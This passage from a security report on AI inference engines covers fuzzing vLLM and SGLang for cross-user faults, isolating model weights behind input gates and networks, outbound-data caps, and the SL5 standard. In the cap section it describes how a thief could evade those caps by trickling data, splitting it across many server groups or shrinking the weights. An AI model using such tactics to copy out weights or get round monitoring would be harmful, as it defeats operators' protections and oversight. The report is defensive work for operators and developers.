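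Engines process requests from several users together and reuse stored results between them, so some faults appear only when particular requests overlap. GRIEF therefore generates a timed sequence of requests from several clients and runs it on a live server. It then shifts the timing, adds or cancels requests, or joins parts of two sequences, and concentrates on sequences that caused odd behaviour or heavy load.

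Wrong answers are hard to recognise because a model's output can vary for harmless reasons. GRIEF replays a suspicious request under controlled conditions and finds the first token at which the two answers differ. If the model gave both tokens almost the same probability, the cause is probably rounding, and GRIEF discards the case. If the original token was much less likely, the engine probably interfered with the answer.

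The researchers ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a small model, and found 15 possible vulnerabilities. The engines' developers confirmed ten, and two had CVEs when the paper came out. The paper gives a breakdown for 13 of the 15.

| Type of flaw | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's request corrupts another's answer | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| One user's request slows everyone else | 2 | 2 | 2 |
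| The server crashes or hangs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one test of a corruption flaw, a model that normally gave the correct answer of 87 to a school arithmetic problem answered 63 in all ten trials when an attacker's request ran alongside it. The answer was fluent and the server reported no error, but the attacker could not control what the wrong answer would be. In a test of a slowdown flaw in vLLM, one client that never had more than one request in progress almost stopped the service for others. Over 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests got even a first token, whereas 3,618 had finished in the period before the attack.

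Zhao and colleagues report no individual flaw present in both engines, although each engine had flaws of all three types. This fits the view that engine developers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, but the researchers weren't tracing where the code came from. The campaign also lasted only eight hours, and a longer one might have found a common flaw.

None of the flaws described in the GRIEF paper gave an attacker the weights or a way to run code. GRIEF, a fuzzer, sends only valid requests through the public interface, so it would not have found the pickle flaws on internal links. Its main advantage for shared software is that it can test several engines, since only a small part of it is specific to each one.

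### Audits and the people who make repairs

A sponsored audit of vLLM led to Starlette's repair, which shows how much one paid review can achieve. But an audit covers only the code as it existed at the time, and inference engines change quickly. Automatic tools such as GRIEF can run on each version.

AI has made it easier to search for vulnerabilities, so repairing them is likely to be the bottleneck. SGLang's developers did not answer CERT/CC, most of the maintainers Reid and colleagues sent a patch to did not reply, and Starlette's fix had to wait for one busy person. Sending busy maintainers more reports may even do harm, since complaints about slow work helped the xz attacker become a maintainer.

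Sponsors would do better to pay for repairs as well as searches for vulnerabilities. They could supply tested patches, fund a maintainer's time, or pay someone to answer security reports. Frontier developers have the money to do this and depend on some of these projects, but a repair to a public library also helps their competitors. A developer can instead fix its own copy privately, but it then has to reapply the fix whenever it takes a new version.

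Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve AI companies' security problems. The argument concerns the companies' own defences, but it is at least as strong for a free library, whose maintainers earn nothing from making it safer.

### Keeping strangers' files away from the weights

Running the model is the only step in answering a request that needs the weights. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic describes this step as a series of mathematical operations, such as matrix multiplication, that need direct access to the input and the weights. An operator can receive web requests, check keys, decode video and split text into tokens on machines that have no copy of the weights and no permission to fetch one.

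Suppose a user sends a one-minute video with a question. The web server checks the user's key and passes the file to a decoder in a small virtual machine with no network connection. The decoder returns 60 frames of 448 by 448 pixels. A short program, the gate, checks the frames and the question's tokens and forwards them to the machines that hold the model weights, which return only the answer's tokens. An attacker who exploited a flaw like FFmpeg's in the decoder would control an empty virtual machine that the operator deletes after decoding.

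The uncompressed frames total about 36 megabytes and take roughly 0.03 seconds to send over a ten-gigabit link. A user would not notice the delay, but the operator has to maintain a second set of machines and the gate.

The gate protects the weights only if it accepts very little. It can require that every token number is within the model's vocabulary, that each frame has the expected size, and that the few permitted settings are within fixed ranges. Its message format should have no field for a file path, a network address or a function. Several flaws in SGLang and LMDeploy depended on engines accepting these from users. Customers would lose some features, such as supplying their own functions, but the gate's code would be short enough for one person to read in full.

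A gate would not stop the faults that Zhao and colleagues found, because valid requests trigger them. An attacker might also find a flaw in the gate itself, and this is more likely if the gate uses the same library as the web server in front of it.

Networks need similar separation. The engine's machines can exchange data on a network that the web servers cannot reach, and a firewall can stop the engine's machines from opening connections to the outside. For the SGLang flaws of July 2026, CERT/CC recommended separating networks and disabling unused parts of the interface, which operators could do without waiting for the project's maintainers.

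### Capping outgoing data

Even if an intruder reaches the model weights, the operator can still slow their theft. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems where its weights are stored. Unusual traffic can trigger a block. Anthropic said that setting the limits had forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

Copying out a one-terabyte model, for example, takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second and about 11.6 days at one megabyte per second. A cap on outbound data at the lower rate can still be enough for a text service. If the model writes 50 tokens per second for each user and each token number takes four bytes, an answer needs 200 bytes per second, provided that the web server outside the cap adds the formatting.

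| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte | Answers it can carry at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | 5,000,000 |
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | 500,000 |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 50,000 |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 5,000 |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 500 |

A thief who used the whole allowance would stop the service for customers, and somebody would notice. A patient thief might use only 5 per cent and hide the stolen data among ordinary answers. With an allowance of one megabyte per second, that theft would take about 230 days.

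The cap therefore gives the operator time to notice the theft, but it helps little if nobody is monitoring for it. The earliest prompt theft that Dragos uncovered went on for months without the hosting company knowing. In three months, a thief using a full megabyte per second could copy the example model more than seven times.

Large services run many copies of a model. If 100 groups of machines each have a cap of one megabyte per second, an intruder in all of them can take a different hundredth of the weights from each and finish in under three hours. Shared code makes this much easier, because one flaw in the engine gives access to every group. The operator also needs a cap on the total transfer rate and alarms that compare the groups. A thief can halve the transfer by storing each number in half as many bits before sending the weights, often with only a small loss of quality.

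Caps don't protect small secrets. The names and addresses taken from NEAR AI would have passed through any of the caps in the table within seconds, and so would a stolen password or a description of a training method. A cap also can't stop an intruder from using the model on the operator's own GPUs or replacing its weights, as happened at Prime Intellect. It can't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, or a customer from training another model on the model's answers.

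### What the highest security levels require

RAND's 2024 report urged developers to start long projects for the highest security levels, including physical limits on outgoing data, completely isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that runs a model without revealing its weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn SL5 into detailed rules. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but their involvement does not mean the companies endorse the rules.

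The standard is a preliminary draft and covers only measures that take years to prepare. It places the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines with as little software as possible. Only programs on an approved list may run there, after they have been tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers may not write and run code interactively there. The GPUs or other chips must check signatures on the code they run and be able to block the host machine from accessing their memory, even if an intruder controls the host. That would reduce the harm from a flaw in a driver or in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit.

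Thiergart and colleagues say less about software dependencies. They say a company should develop its own version of a critical component if the supply-chain risk is unacceptable, and keep the source code, build scripts and tests. Most of their other supply-chain rules concern hardware. The draft calls for an inventory of direct suppliers, which would include NVIDIA but probably not the volunteers behind FFmpeg. A signed engine could still contain copied flaws, so the rules depend heavily on the quality of testing.

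The rules on isolation are much stricter. The network that contains the enclaves has no connection to any outside network. Each enclave sits in a single building and has no direct network link to other enclaves. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so an intruder who controls the software cannot raise the cap. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. The draft sets no figure for the cap, and it says companies will need other controls if a model's necessary output is not much smaller than its weights. According to the draft, the rule on disks may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

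A public chatbot could not run under these rules, because customers would need a connection from outside. The draft is meant for a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research. It would close the route that NEAR AI's attacker probably used, because outsiders could not reach the engine. A developer that wants to sell access to the same weights has to rely on measures like the gate and the cap, with a higher risk.

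### What developers have adopted, and what it costs

Anthropic has published more detail than most. In its May 2025 security report, it said that it scanned its dependencies for known flaws, verified packages, and signed the software it built. It also said that it allowed only approved programs on employees' devices and required a second person's approval for access to model weights. Just over 5 per cent of its staff worked on security.

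These measures may not apply equally everywhere the weights are held. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post, argues that the company promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to withstand corporate spies, including those at the cloud companies that host its models, and that it probably could not. Anthropic says in its report that outside partners must have equivalent controls, but the public cannot check how well those controls work.

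Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows how hard isolation is for a working company. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it moved staff to a long list of smaller improvements that it expected to do more for safety. By October it had prototyped doing its main work under extreme security, chiefly to measure the lost productivity, but it did not publish the measurements. It also planned to put some inference systems in isolated environments soon.

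Anthropic had also begun signing the tokens that pass between its internal systems and had built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. A check like that could have exposed the replaced model at Prime Intellect.

Judging by SGLang's measurements, lost computing speed is probably the smallest drawback. The demand on engineers' time is far greater, because they have to split the engine, write the gate and give up trying things directly on the real model.

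Testing and signing every new version delays repairs, which is dangerous now that attackers can quickly turn a published fix into an attack. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping software that handles strangers' data outside the protected area around the model weights, so that they can update it within hours. The code inside the protected area can then change more slowly. But new models often need new engine code, so that code will never be as stable as a security team would like.

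### Which measure would have helped in each case

| Case | To prevent or remove the flaw | To limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowMQ and the 2026 pickle flaws | Data-only messages, and an automatic check for unsafe calls | A separate network for internal links |
| SGLang's open weight transfer | An access key required by default | No outgoing connections, and a cap |
| FFmpeg in vLLM | An inventory of bundled libraries, and builds without unused decoders | Decoding on a machine without the weights |
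| Starlette | An earlier audit, and access checks that use the original path | A separate key check in front of the server |
| NVIDIA's Container Toolkit | NVIDIA's own repairs | Only signed images, and a virtual machine around each customer |
| xz | Paid help for the maintainer, and a close comparison of releases with the source | A login service that outsiders cannot reach |
| LiteLLM, both releases | A waiting period before installing new versions | A list of the only addresses the gateway may contact |
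| NEAR AI | Unknown, because the company has not identified the flaw | No route from the engine to older systems |

Some of these measures would have helped only partly. A list of permitted addresses would have stopped LiteLLM's malicious code from sending credentials to the attackers' server, but the code might still have hidden them in traffic to a permitted cloud service. The virtual machine listed in the toolkit's row also needs protection from flaws in the driver.

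At NEAR AI, separating the systems would not have protected the prompts on the server. The company could only have reduced how many customers' requests each server handled.
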